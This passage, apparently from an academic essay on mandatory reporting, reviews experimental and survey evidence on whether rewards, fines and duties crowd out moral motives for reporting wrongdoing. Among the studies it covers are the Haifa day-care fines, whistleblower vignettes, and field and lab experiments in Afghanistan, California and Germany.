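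Visibility seems to affect whether people perform civic duties. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's study of the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland. Voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had turned out. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communities it fell.

Payment may also lead a doctor who used to ask whether the law required a report to ask instead whether the fee was worth the trouble. Underhill links this worry to the philosopher Michael Sandel's argument that market thinking pushes out moral thinking. People who think in market terms may also hold out for more than the first payment offered. Underhill recalls that when the US Treasury considered paying banks to lend during the financial crisis, commentators warned that banks would stop lending until the subsidy arrived. Similarly, a company could hold back reports while a legislature debated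 paying for them.

A company can hold out for a better price as easily as a person can, because doing so requires no moral motive. Underhill thinks that crowding out in the strict sense, where payment weakens a moral motive, should concern us only when the recipient is an individual, because a firm has no conscience to erode. That seems right about the firm's own calculations, but someone inside the firm still has to notice the event and write it up. It is less clear how paying the company would affect that person's sense of duty, since they may never receive any of the money.

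### Fines for late parents and reckless drivers

Few of the best-known experiments on crowding out involve a legal duty. The most famous comes fairly close, because it concerns a contractual obligation.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. Their contract with parents gave the hours but did not specify what would happen if parents came late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came ten or more minutes late were charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child on their monthly bill. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine and told any parents who asked that it had been a trial.

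In those six centres, late arrivals averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and about 19 in the last four weeks, after it had ended. In the other four, the average fell from 10 to about 8. The increase in the six fined centres was statistically significant and appeared in each of them.

The fine may have removed parents' guilt about arriving late, but "A Fine Is a Price" also offers an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. At first, parents did not know how the owner would respond to repeated lateness, and they were careful because the owner might expel their child. When the owner announced a modest fine, they learned that this was probably the worst that could happen, and they still knew it after the fine was cancelled. In the terms of the reporting condition, parents may have lowered their estimate of *F* while *M* stayed the same. An authority that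 published a small standard charge for late incident reports could have the same effect.

The fine was also small. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine for one child was at or slightly above the market price of half an hour's care. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a very large fine would probably have stopped parents coming late. Late parents were also certain to be caught, because a teacher had to wait with the child, whereas someone who fails to report an incident has a much better chance of going undetected.

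Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that Israeli drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of getting caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights to begin with, but they responded as strongly as drivers without a record. Stopping at a red light is a legal duty, so in that respect this study is a better guide to mandatory reporting than the day-care study. The two findings are compatible because drivers already knew that running a red light carried a fine, so a higher fine gave them no reason to worry less about the consequences, whereas the day-care parents were facing a fine for the first time. Reporting laws that already carry penalties seem closer to the red-light case.

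Other researchers later presented the day-care case in an online survey. Respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to come late, and their answers returned to normal once the fine was removed. A companion survey about declaring income for tax, which is a legal duty to report to an authority, found the same pattern. Both surveys asked about imaginary situations, and people may overstate how much a fine would affect their behaviour. Still, the results make it harder to treat the Haifa finding as a general law about fines.

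### Rewards for good deeds

Most experiments with rewards concern things that people are free not to do. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), by the economists who ran the day-care study, describes an experiment in which pairs of Israeli schoolchildren collected money for charity. Unpaid pairs raised about 239 shekels on average, pairs offered a bonus worth 1% of their collection raised about 154, and pairs offered 10% raised about 219. The researchers paid the bonuses, so they did not come out of the charity's money. The results resemble the pattern in the doctor's table. In both, a small reward did harm and a larger one undid most of it.

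Underhill describes a Swiss survey by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, which asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their town. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the question included compensation. When the economists checked whether people were holding out for more money, only 5% thought the amount was too low, and almost nobody who refused it changed their mind when the sum went up. The offers were hypothetical, though, and accepting a burden for the country's benefit is very different from filling in a required form.

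Blood donation gives a more mixed picture. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. They offered some people nothing, some about $7, and some about $7 that they could pass on to a cancer charity. Bénabou and Tirole report how many agreed:

| | No payment | About $7 | About $7, with the option of giving it to charity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
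| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

Payment put off many women, but the option to give the money to charity reversed this effect. The increase among men was not statistically significant. Bénabou and Tirole's model can explain this difference with the added assumption that women care more than men about seeming compassionate. The six groups averaged about 40 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A reporting fee could include the same charity option, which costs nothing extra and could avoid putting off the people most likely to resent payment.

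Much larger trials of payment for vaccination found no such harm. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) offered a random group of Swedes 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first vaccine dose. The offer raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 72%. Schneider and colleagues (2023) then used vaccination records and surveys to study the people who had received the offer. They found no harm to later vaccination, trust or moral attitudes, and could rule out even small effects. They also told Americans about state payments for vaccination and again found no harm.

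Vaccination was voluntary in Sweden, so these trials aren't direct evidence about a legal duty. But many people saw it as a civic obligation, most were already complying, and the payment was modest. Critics of payment would expect harm under these conditions, and Schneider and colleagues looked specifically for harm that a rise in vaccinations could have masked. The trials deserve more weight than the much smaller blood-donation experiment in predicting how a small fee would affect people who mostly report already.

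### When the payments stop

The doctor's table assumed that the moral motive stays low after the reward ends, and the Haifa parents did keep coming late after the fine ended. Other cases that Underhill collects went differently. In one experiment that paid students to visit the gym, those who already went regularly went less often after the payments stopped, but those who had not been going kept up the habit. When a manufacturer scrapped a long-standing bonus for its welders, production dipped, then recovered over the following months. Some of what looks like lasting damage may be temporary disappointment at losing a payment. The gym result also fits the idea that payment does more harm to people who already do the right thing than to those who don't, which suggests that payment makes more sense for a duty that most people ignore.

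*Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026), by one of the economists behind the Haifa study, summarises the effects of money in experiments, which depend on the context. Low pay can undermine people's own motives, and very high stakes can make people perform worse under pressure. The paper also cites replication rates of 61% for experiments in economics and 36% in psychology. Even the 61% rate is a reason not to base a reporting law on a single striking result.

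### What a count of reports would miss

Underhill sorts the possible harms of crowding out by whether they affect behaviour, autonomy or values. Quality may suffer even when more people act. Underhill cites a meta-analysis of 183 studies by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in which people's own interest in a task mattered more for the quality of their work, while incentives explained more of the differences in quantity. People paid per book may pick short books. A clinic paid per report could send in the easy cases first, or split one outbreak into several reports. An authority can limit this by paying only for complete reports, but then it has to check that they are complete.

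Payment can also change who takes part. Bénabou and Tirole mention a 1973 study in which payment brought in new blood donors while regular unpaid donors gave less. A reporting duty fixes who must report, so this matters less for duty-holders than for insiders and outsiders, who can choose whether to report. Payment may also weaken motives for other tasks. Underhill notes that the worry is greatest when several tasks belong to the same relationship, such as the one between a citizen and the government. If so, a doctor who gets used to payment for reporting measles might become less willing to help the health department with anything else.

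The concern about autonomy is that a reward can be too large to refuse, or that checking who has earned it requires intrusive monitoring. This concern has little force for duty-holders, whom the law already compels, but more for an insider who risks a career in the hope of an award that may never arrive. The concern about values is that payment could erode civic spirit even while it improves behaviour. Sandel compares civic spirit to a muscle that grows with use, while some economists treat it as a scarce resource that incentives help to save. Underhill says researchers still need to find out which is right.

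Underhill also lists possible benefits of crowding out, and describes them as untested. Replacing personal motives with a standard payment might make people's behaviour more predictable, which would help an authority that wants comparable reports from every hospital. It might also displace bad motives such as racial prejudice, which could matter for reports of suspected child abuse if prejudice affects which families people report. But in Underhill's preliminary test, incentives seemed to make people more susceptible to racial bias.

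Incentives that fail can still be informative. San Francisco once made public transport free on smoggy days, and commuters took more car trips. Investigators found that the free rides had attracted so many shoppers and leisure travellers that commuters drove to avoid the crowds. A health department whose fee produced no extra reports might discover that doctors had never known which infections they had to report.

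## Survey experiments on rewards and duties

Blood donors and late parents are in a very different position from a doctor who must report a case of measles. Other researchers have studied reporting itself, mostly through vignette experiments, in which people read randomly varied stories and say what they would do or approve of. For example, a researcher might ask 1,000 nurses to imagine discovering that a colleague steals painkillers from the ward. Every version of the story would mention a legal duty to report the theft, but half the nurses would also read that the health authority pays $50 per report. Because the versions are assigned at random, a large gap between the two groups' answers would almost certainly be due to the $50.

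Vignettes let researchers compare rules that no legislature has passed, and they cost little. But participants only imagine losing a friend or filling in a form, which are part of *C* in the reporting condition, so they probably promise more reports than they would make. The comparison would still hold if both groups exaggerated equally, but nurses who have just read about the $50 may be especially keen to show that money doesn't sway them. The vignette also tells every participant about the rule, which many real duty-holders may never have heard of.

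Researchers can avoid some of this self-flattery by asking respondents what other people would do. Feldman (2011), in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*, cites work by psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, who found that people overrate their own ethical behaviour but predict other people's fairly accurately. Money seems to be an exception, since Feldman also cites a study in which people overestimated how much payment would affect their peers' willingness to give blood. People may therefore understate how much money affects them and overstate how much it affects others.

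### Rewards, duties, protection and liability

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, ran survey experiments with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. They compared four ways a law might get employees to report illegal conduct: a reward, protection from retaliation, a duty to report, and liability for staying silent. According to Tilton (2018), in *Women and Whistleblowing*, they also examined how the answers varied with the setting, the employee and the severity of the misconduct. The participants were insiders, but they would also be duty-holders under a law that requires employees to report.

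Feldman and Lobel found that offering money led to less reporting in some cases. Opponents of rewards can cite this result, but only for those cases, and it concerns what employees said they would do.

According to Feldman, employees with a strong inner motive to report gave much the same answers whichever rule they read about, while some of the incentives changed the answers of those with a weak motive. This fits poorly with the theory of crowding out, in which people with a strong motive have the most motivation to lose. If strong motives are as stable as these employees claimed, the dutiful doctor's motive would fall much less than the earlier table assumed. But the most conscientious employees may also be the most likely to insist that nothing would change their minds.

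*Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, a newer vignette survey, found similar results. It combined stories about whistleblowing with a test of social value orientation, which measures how much weight people give to others' interests as well as their own. People who gave more weight to others responded to money for reporting outside the organisation but remained committed to reporting inside it. Rewards also discouraged them less than they discouraged people who put themselves first. Concern for others predicted whistleblowing at least as well as demographic and contextual factors did.

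Strong motives did not prevent crowding out in every survey, however. In a study of recycling by Feldman and Oren Perez, people strongly committed to the environment were more willing to recycle when the fine for not doing so was low, while weakly committed people were more willing when it was high. An authority that raises its fine for missed reports might therefore gain reports from indifferent duty-holders and lose some from committed ones. The committed people may have been easier to put off because recycling is less serious than reporting a crime or a dangerous defect.

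Payment may also affect which wrongdoing people report. In an earlier experiment by Feldman and Lobel, people who reported for external reasons chose to report misconduct that was less risky for them personally, regardless of how much it harmed the organisation. A flat reward could therefore bring in many reports about a junior colleague's expenses and few about a chief executive's fraud. Paying reporters a share of the penalty works against this because serious cases pay more.

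Participants predicted that they would be more likely to report their employer than their colleagues would, and that their colleagues would be more likely to do so than most people. They also thought that a high reward would motivate other people, especially strangers, much more strongly than a duty to report. Legislators may share this view of strangers and so choose money where a duty would have worked. Feldman adds that people who think everyone else acts for money may stop relying on their own better motives. But the participants may have been right about strangers and wrong about themselves, and a survey of intentions can't show whether they were.

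Participants also thought better of someone who reported under threat of a fine than of someone who reported when awards were offered. Feldman argues that exposing one's own employer raises questions of loyalty, so a person who chooses to do it when money is on offer looks opportunistic. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a fine hides a person's good motives just as a reward does, so this result suggests that the model treats the two too much alike. Unlike an insider with an award, one with a legal duty can tell angry colleagues that the law left no choice.

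A duty to report might matter more for some employees than for others. Tilton, considering a possible New York law on financial whistleblowers, concluded from existing research that including such a duty could increase women's participation. Tilton also warned that findings about female employees in general might not hold for professional women in finance, and called for research on that group.

There is some evidence that legal requirements can strengthen people's motives. Feldman and Tom Tyler studied employees' views of performance review hearings. Fair hearings did more to make employees see the workplace as fair and follow its rules when the employees believed the law required the hearings. This makes it plausible that a reporting law raises *M* as well as *F*, although the study concerned an employer's duty to hold hearings, not an employee's duty to report.

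### Wrongdoing too small for an award

Many award programmes, like NHTSA's, pay nothing for small cases. The minimum recovery for an award is $1 million at the SEC and as much as $2 million at the US tax authority, according to a Florida Atlantic University press release, *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017).

Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017), in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, tested how such a minimum affects people who discover a smaller fraud. Their participants, who included auditors and accountants, read about a fraud committed by a superior and judged how likely a potential whistleblower was to report it through a hotline. When a programme existed but the fraud was below its minimum, participants thought the whistleblower was less likely to report promptly than if there were no programme, and more likely to wait for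 the fraud to grow.

Wainberg's explanation is that mentioning money turns a question of right and wrong into a comparison of gains and losses. Somebody who cannot get the money then sees mainly the risks of speaking up. In the reporting condition, *M* has fallen while *R* is still zero, as for the doctor whose reward the authority has withdrawn.

The minimum may also discourage reports by signaling which cases the SEC wants. An employee who learns that the SEC pays only for cases above $1 million may reasonably conclude that it has little interest in a $300,000 fraud and that reporting one would be a risk for nothing. This explanation also fits the result, and it suggests a cheaper remedy, which is for the authority to tell people that it wants small cases and visibly act on some of them. If Wainberg is right, such assurances would help less, and the authority would do better to pay something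 for small cases or advertise its awards less widely.

A minimum recovery for rewards can tempt insiders to wait. Suppose a fraud has reached $900,000 and grows by $100,000 a month, and the programme pays 10% of any recovery of $1 million or more. If the authority eventually recovers the whole sum, an insider who reports today earns nothing, while one who waits a month earns $100,000. The victims lose another $100,000 during that month. An insider who cares only about money might never have reported without the programme, so even a late report from that person is a gain. The programme does harm when it delays reports from insiders who would otherwise have reported at once.

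The experiment may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, participants were predicting someone else's behaviour, and people who overestimate how much money motivates others would also overestimate the effect of missing out on it. Second, the fraud in the story was below the minimum for an award, whereas real insiders often cannot tell whether a case will reach it. The SEC's minimum applies to the money it recovers, which may not be known for years, so an insider with a borderline case could still hope for an award.

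The result is more troubling for laws that require reports, because many of them carry modest penalties. If the largest possible fine for a missed report were $500,000, a programme with a $1 million minimum would never pay for exposing a single missed report, and staff would hear about awards they could not earn. A legislature that wants insiders to expose missed reports would need a lower minimum or a small fixed award.

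### Approval of penalties and rewards

People may reject a scheme that works. In *When Do People Prefer Carrots to Sticks?*, Evers, Inbar and colleagues (2016) ran 13 studies of how people judge policies that reward good conduct or penalise its absence. The studies measured acceptance, not whether either kind of policy changes conduct.

A reward and a penalty usually have different results, which might give people good reasons to prefer one. To remove those reasons, the researchers mostly used ranked lists, where moving one group up has the same effect as moving everyone else down. In one story, the government wanted more organ donors. Some participants read that donors who later needed an organ would get credit for an extra month on the waiting list, and others read that non-donors would lose a month. The order of the list is the same either way, but 72% of those who read about the reward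 rated it positively, compared with 20% of those who read about the penalty. When the story concerned something people had to do, participants preferred the penalty. The researchers call this pattern the matching effect.

The table gives average ratings from the first two sets of studies, on a scale from −5 to 5.

| Behaviour | Required? | Reward for doing it | Penalty for not doing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
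| Being an organ donor | No | 1.09 | −1.93 |
| Community service, for a place in a popular apartment complex | No | 2.89 | 1.06 |
| Voluntary overtime | No | 0.03 | −1.24 |
| Pupils' community service beyond the required 12 hours | No | 0.36 | −0.26 |
| The pupils' required 12 hours | Yes | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| Keeping out of disabled parking spaces | Yes | −0.14 | 1.18 |
| Not cheating in an exam | Yes | −0.54 | 2.94 |

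The ratings for required behaviour are milder than the name of the effect suggests. People preferred the penalty each time, but on average they were close to neutral about the reward. The exam and parking rewards were also rather strange, since nearly everyone would receive them for not doing something. The pupils' 12 required hours are closest to a reporting duty, because the pupils had to act. In that case, people rated the penalty only 0.63 points above the reward, and the gap narrowly missed statistical significance, although the reversal in preference between required and extra hours was significant. People also rated the reward for the required hours a little higher than the reward for extra ones. These results are weak evidence that the public would object to paying people for required reports.

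Evers and colleagues then tested whether they could make the effect disappear. The preference for rewarding donors persisted when participants wrote out what the policy meant for donors and non-donors, when they saw both versions side by side, and when the story explained that officials had chosen the wording by tossing a coin. It vanished only when the stated purpose clashed with the policy, for example when officials moved donors up the list "to punish nondonors". People were apparently judging the policy by whether it was a reward or a punishment, not by its results. But all these follow-up tests used voluntary behaviour. Only three of the 13 studies concerned an obligation, so there is less evidence for the half of the effect that matters most for mandatory reporting.

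The last study asked students about a rule that affected them. Students in a psychology course at a Dutch university had made posters, and the best three would each win a €40 gift certificate. The course coordinator supposedly wanted their opinions on a new scoring rule. Some read that posters in English would gain 20 points, and others read that posters in any other language would lose 20. Among the 82 students who answered, 67% of those who read about the bonus objected to it, and 88% of those who read about the deduction objected. Only 13 had written their posters in English, so most students stood to lose under either wording.

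The choice between a reward and a penalty may also affect whether people see an act as optional. Evers and colleagues describe an experiment by Mulder (2008), in which participants watched people decide how many tokens to give to somebody else. In one version, people who gave fewer than seven paid a penalty, and in the other, people who gave at least seven received a bonus. Participants judged those who gave fewer than seven more harshly in the penalty version. This supports the objection that paying for a duty makes it look optional, although the participants were watching a game whose rules were new to them. A doctor who has known about a legal duty for 20 years would learn less about that duty from a new fee.

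People find penalties the fairest policy, but they may also be the one that an authority can apply least often. In the parking and exam stories, the penalty fell on people who had been caught, whereas an authority seldom catches those who fail to report.

### Adding a small reward to an existing duty

Comparing a reward with a duty doesn't show what happens when a legislature combines them. Still, the surveys give some reason to expect that a small reward would have little effect. People who already feel bound to report say that incentives hardly affect them, and people who don't may want more than a token sum. A reward could also reduce the respect that reporters get for acting under a legal obligation, though this matters less where few people know who has reported.

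Researchers also disagree about which reward sizes do the most harm. In the Israeli charity experiment, the lowest payment did the most harm, but Feldman's review of the research puts the greatest risk of crowding out at intermediate payments. A health department can't get a safe amount from this literature and would have to test several.

The certainty of the payment may matter as well as its size. Feldman and Shahar Lifshitz asked people whether they would hire a salaried worker or a contractor when the law gave a financial advantage to one choice. A guaranteed advantage swayed respondents' own decisions, while a merely probable one had no significant effect. Respondents expected even an uncertain advantage to sway others. If reporting works similarly, a fixed fee would intrude on a doctor's thinking more than an award that might never arrive. But hiring is already a business decision,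 so money is less out of place there.

Penalties also need careful design. In experiments by Feldman and Doron Teichman, people were more likely to see a payment as the price of doing harm, and not as a punishment, when it was certain rather than uncertain, paid in advance rather than afterwards, or paid to the injured party rather than the government. The Haifa fine was certain and was added to the centre's own bill, which may partly explain why parents treated it as a price. A penalty for failing to report normally comes afterwards, goes to the government and depends on the failure being discovered, so people should see it as a punishment.

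Feldman also suggests that a legislature should ask how many people it needs to persuade. Whistleblowing needs only a few employees to come forward, so the law can concentrate on the most committed and avoid putting them off. When only one doctor has seen a patient, however, a reporting duty depends on that doctor. Suppose ten engineers know about the same incident and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will report. If an award stops five of them from reporting and doubles the chance for the other five to 40%, the expected number of reports is still two, but the chance that the authority hears about the incident rises to 92%. If ten doctors each see a different patient, the same change in motives still leaves eight of the ten infections unreported on average.

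## Experiments in which reporting had real consequences

What people say they would report is a rather poor guide to what they do report, according to research cited in *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016). Several economists have therefore run experiments in which participants earn or lose money by reporting, and a report can hurt somebody else. The sums are small and most participants are students, but those who want to look honest usually have to give up money to do so.

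### A bare command compared with rewards and fines

Schmolke and Utikal put 505 participants into groups of five and gave each person 100 points, worth five euro cents apiece. One member could switch to a less equal division, which raised that person and one other member to 120 points, cut a third to 60 and left the other two at 100. Three members saw the choice: the other member who gained, the one who lost, and one of the two it didn't affect. The fifth member could take points away from the wrongdoer, but knew nothing about the choice unless a witness reported it. The computer picked one of the three witnesses at random, and reporting cost that witness six points, or 30 cents.

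The command groups' instructions obliged witnesses to inform the fifth member, but nothing happened to those who stayed silent. In other groups, a witness received 10 or 50 points for reporting, or lost 10 or 50 for staying silent. The table shows the share of witnesses who chose to report.

| Rule | All witnesses | Those who profited | Those unaffected | Those who lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
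| No incentive | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Command | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 points | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 points | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The command is the closest laboratory counterpart to a reporting duty that nobody enforces. It raised reporting by 22 percentage points, half as much as the smaller reward did. If reporting rose evenly with payment, a reward of about 25 cents (five points in the experiment) would have had the same effect. The command had the most effect on witnesses who profited from the misconduct, the nearest equivalent to a company that gains by keeping quiet. Two of 17 such witnesses reported without the command, and eight of 17 with it. These groups are small, and the rise was only marginally significant.

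Fines worked better than rewards, although the money at stake was the same. A witness who reported ended up four points better off than one who kept quiet, whether the incentive was a 10-point reward or a 10-point fine. Schmolke and Utikal suggest this is because people dislike risk, or mind losing points more than they enjoy gaining them.

The fines in this experiment were certain, but real ones seldom are. If only one silent witness in ten were fined, the expected loss from silence would be one point under the small fine and five under the large one, both less than the six points that reporting costs. Schmolke and Utikal conclude that rewards are probably the better tool where detection is unlikely, and that a command is worth adding because it costs almost nothing.

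They saw no strong sign that rewards crowded out better motives, but their design could hardly have revealed it. Even the smaller reward exceeded the cost of reporting, so witnesses who cared only about money had a reason to report. They accept that crowding out might have appeared with a lower reward, as it did for the doctor offered $20 in the earlier table.

The large reward may also have encouraged misconduct. Six of 18 participants chose the unequal division when a witness could earn 50 points by reporting it, compared with one of 17 when there was no incentive. Perhaps some of them thought the reward made up for the harm, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

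Experiments on price-fixing cartels come closer to the case where the state pays the party that caused the event. Schmolke and Utikal describe one by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, in which lighter fines for members who confessed reduced the number of cartels. When the confessor also received the other members' fines, cartels were common and prices high. Bigoni and colleagues had participants play repeatedly and got a more favourable result. Cartels were more common with rewards than with lighter fines alone, but members reported each other so often that prices fell. Paying wrongdoers to report can therefore produce many reports without reducing wrongdoing.

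### Loyalty and public judgment

The witnesses in Erlangen had no ties to the person they reported. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and tried to create such ties by having groups of three earn money together in quizzes and sums. One of the three then became the manager. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by solving hard multiplications or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six other participants who played the public. The two employees received part of the fund, so they profited from the offence. If an employee reported it, that employee lost $2.50 and the manager lost $7. In some sessions, the reporter also received $5.

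Across sessions, the researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the offence cost them money and whether they could send the reporter a smiling, neutral or frowning face. Employees knew the rules before deciding whether to report. The table shows how many did.

| Public knows of its loss | Public can judge the reporter | No reward | $5 reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
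| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 points in three of the four comparisons. Contrary to what Bénabou and Tirole's theory might suggest, it worked well in front of an audience. Across all the sessions, 63% of the public sent reporters a smiling face and 4% a frowning one, and nobody frowned at a reporter who had received a reward. Butler and colleagues suggest that the public took the reward as a sign that reporting was the right thing to do. Feldman and Lobel's respondents were less approving of paid reporters, but they were judging someone who exposed an employer rather than someone they had known for an hour in a laboratory.

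Public judgment lowered reporting by about 15 points when the public didn't know about the harm, perhaps because employees expected to look like snitches. It raised reporting by about 16 points when the public did know, and that rise came entirely from employees who were also offered a reward.

The exception in the table is the case where the public knew about the harm but could not judge the reporter. There, the reward had no effect. Butler and colleagues call this a different type of crowding out and can only speculate about the cause. One possibility is that employees felt a stronger duty towards victims who knew what had happened to them, and that money displaced this sense of duty. The result is troubling for anyone designing a real scheme, because a confidential report about a well-known danger is a similar case. But the comparison involved only 46 employees, ten of whom reported, so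 the result may be due to chance.

Other laboratory work mostly favours rewards. Breuer found that larger rewards brought more reports of tax evasion, and Stikeleather found that rewards increased reports of theft from a company. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in a survey also called *Whistleblowing*, conclude more cautiously that in economic theory rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, reviews the recent experiments and contrasts a field experiment in Afghan schools with the rest.

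### Paying teachers to report absent colleagues

Absence is a serious problem in Afghan schools. Some teachers miss work because of illness or nearby fighting, and others because they are working a second job (Fiorin 2021, *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*). Between July and September 2018, Fiorin and the Ministry of Education had callers phone employees of 151 schools in three provinces. The callers read each employee the names of ten colleagues and asked whether each one had been at work every day of the previous week. In all, 2,040 employees answered, most of them teachers.

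Fiorin varied two things at random. Callers told some employees that they would receive 100 afghanis of phone credit, about $1.30 or two hours' pay, for each colleague they reported absent. Separately, callers told some employees that only researchers would see their answers, so nobody could be punished. They told others that the names might go to the ministry, which might penalise the absent colleagues, for example by cutting their pay or dismissing them. Fiorin never passed on any names, and the callers told everyone so at the end of the call. The table shows the share of employees who reported at least one absence.

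| What might happen to the colleague | No reward | 100 afghanis per report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| A penalty | 15.2% | 10.5% |

Payment almost doubled the share of employees who reported when a report could hurt nobody, but cut it by about a third when a report could lead to a penalty. When a penalty was possible, payment also cut the chance that an employee named any particular colleague from 2.7% to 1.4%, so a ministry that paid would have received about half as many names. The two changes in the table were each statistically significant, as was the difference between them.

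A few months later, Fiorin asked staff at the schools whether reporting absent colleagues was right. Of those who answered, 58% thought it was right without a reward, but 69% thought it was wrong with one, and many called it immoral. Payment reduced reporting only in schools where most staff objected to it. In those schools, 16.3% reported without a reward and 7.4% with one. In the other schools, the rates were 15.2% and 15.9%. Fiorin did not assign these opinions at random, so the two groups of schools may have differed in other ways. Still, an authority could usefully ask people what they think of a payment before offering it.

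The highest reporting rate in the experiment came from employees who received no money and believed that the ministry might act. People seem to report more readily when they expect something to happen. In a second experiment with 364 participants, Schmolke and Utikal varied whether the person who could punish the wrongdoer had also lost points. Punishment was heavier when that person had. Among witnesses who had lost points themselves, 76% reported when the punisher had lost points too, and 44% when the misconduct had not affected the punisher. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) similarly found that reporting systems deterred misconduct when punishment was severe and certain, and that people were then willing to use them. A health department that visibly acts on doctors' reports might get more of them without paying anything.

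### Why payment worked in California and failed in Afghanistan

The clearest difference is whom the report hurts. In California, it cost $7 to a stranger who had chosen to break a rule. In Afghanistan, a colleague could lose their job because of it, and the two would still see each other in a small community. The colleague might also have had a good reason to be away.

The victims also differed. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, they were in the same session as the employees, who knew exactly how much each had lost. The victims of teacher absence are pupils. Most of the staff who approved of unpaid reporting gave reasons such as their commitment to their students and their country, so they did care about the harm. But the phone calls were confidential, so pupils could not thank the staff who made them.

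Fiorin concludes that the size of the reward alone can't explain the result, but accepts that a larger one might have outweighed the objection. The reward was 100 afghanis ($1.30), which is little compensation for making an enemy, whereas in California it was twice the cost of reporting. About three-quarters of Fiorin's participants thought they might face problems for reporting, and they were about eight percentage points less likely to report than the rest. But the same amount worked well when no colleague could suffer, and payment did not noticeably change how risky people thought reporting was.

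Fiorin's preferred explanation for payment's negative effect is that people think it wrong to be paid for harming a peer. The alternative is ordinary crowding out of civic duty. Both would appear as a fall in *M* in the reporting condition, but they have different implications for mandatory reporting. If Fiorin is right, a fee should not harm measles reporting, since nobody punishes the patient. It could do so if payment weakens civic duty in general.

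The experiment can't settle this, because the promise that nobody would be punished also meant that the ministry would learn nothing. Those reports harmed no colleague, but they also did little for pupils, so payment had little civic motive to crowd out. None of Fiorin's four groups could make a report that, like a measles report, helps the public and punishes nobody. An engineer's report of a dangerous AI system may hurt nobody in particular if the regulator wants to know how the system failed, but if it wants to know who approved the release, the engineer is being paid to name a colleague.

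### Unfounded reports

Payment did not make the Afghan reports measurably less accurate, even though the callers offered to pay for every name without checking it. With or without a reward, employees who had been absent from every surprise inspection were more likely to be named than those who had always been present. This check is rough because the inspections took place on other days.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) found a much bigger problem. The experiment offered protection from dismissal instead of money, but that protection is worth a wage to a worker who is about to be dismissed. The 648 participants at the University of Hamburg played employers, employees, prosecutors and third parties. An employer could gain by harming a third party. The employee could report this, whether or not it had happened, and the prosecutor decided whether to investigate.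 Employers made more money by dismissing their less productive employees, but in one version of the game they could not dismiss anyone who had filed a report.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less productive employees reporting real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees reporting real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees reporting when nothing had happened | 23% | 81% |
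| More productive employees reporting when nothing had happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection brought in more true reports and far more unfounded ones. Prosecutors then investigated fewer reports, so more misconduct escaped detection, and employers misbehaved at least as often as they did without protection. The prosecutors' caution was partly sensible, because under the game's payoffs an investigation was worthwhile only if a report had more than a two-thirds chance of being true. The share of reports that were true was 71% without protection and 58% with it.

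Mechtenberg and colleagues then limited protection to employees whose reports an investigation confirmed. Unfounded reports fell to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among more productive ones, and employees still reported most real misconduct. But prosecutors stayed wary and investigated only 79% of reports, even though 76% were now true. If a regulator pays for every report at first and tightens the rules later, its staff might already have stopped trusting the reports.

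The same remedy should work for rewards, since nobody has a reason to invent an incident if payment depends on confirmation. However, honest reporters must then wait. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German nurse who lost several court cases before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour. Infection reports that earn a flat fee are easier to confirm, because a laboratory test can show whether the patient had measles.

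Wallmeier's own experiment tested how protecting reporters affects managers' later trust in employees. A manager could embezzle money from a third party, an employee could report it, and the manager then decided how much money to entrust to the employee. Immunity and anonymity for reporters led to more honest reports and less embezzlement, but also to more false reports. When employees had both protections, managers entrusted them with significantly less. Wallmeier's explanation is that an employee who sees a theft and says nothing shows loyalty, and managers who stop stealing lose this evidence of it. Regulators need not regret the loss of trust earned by covering up theft, but the result shows that a reporting scheme can change how people work together even when nobody files a report.

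### A duty with payment added, then withdrawn

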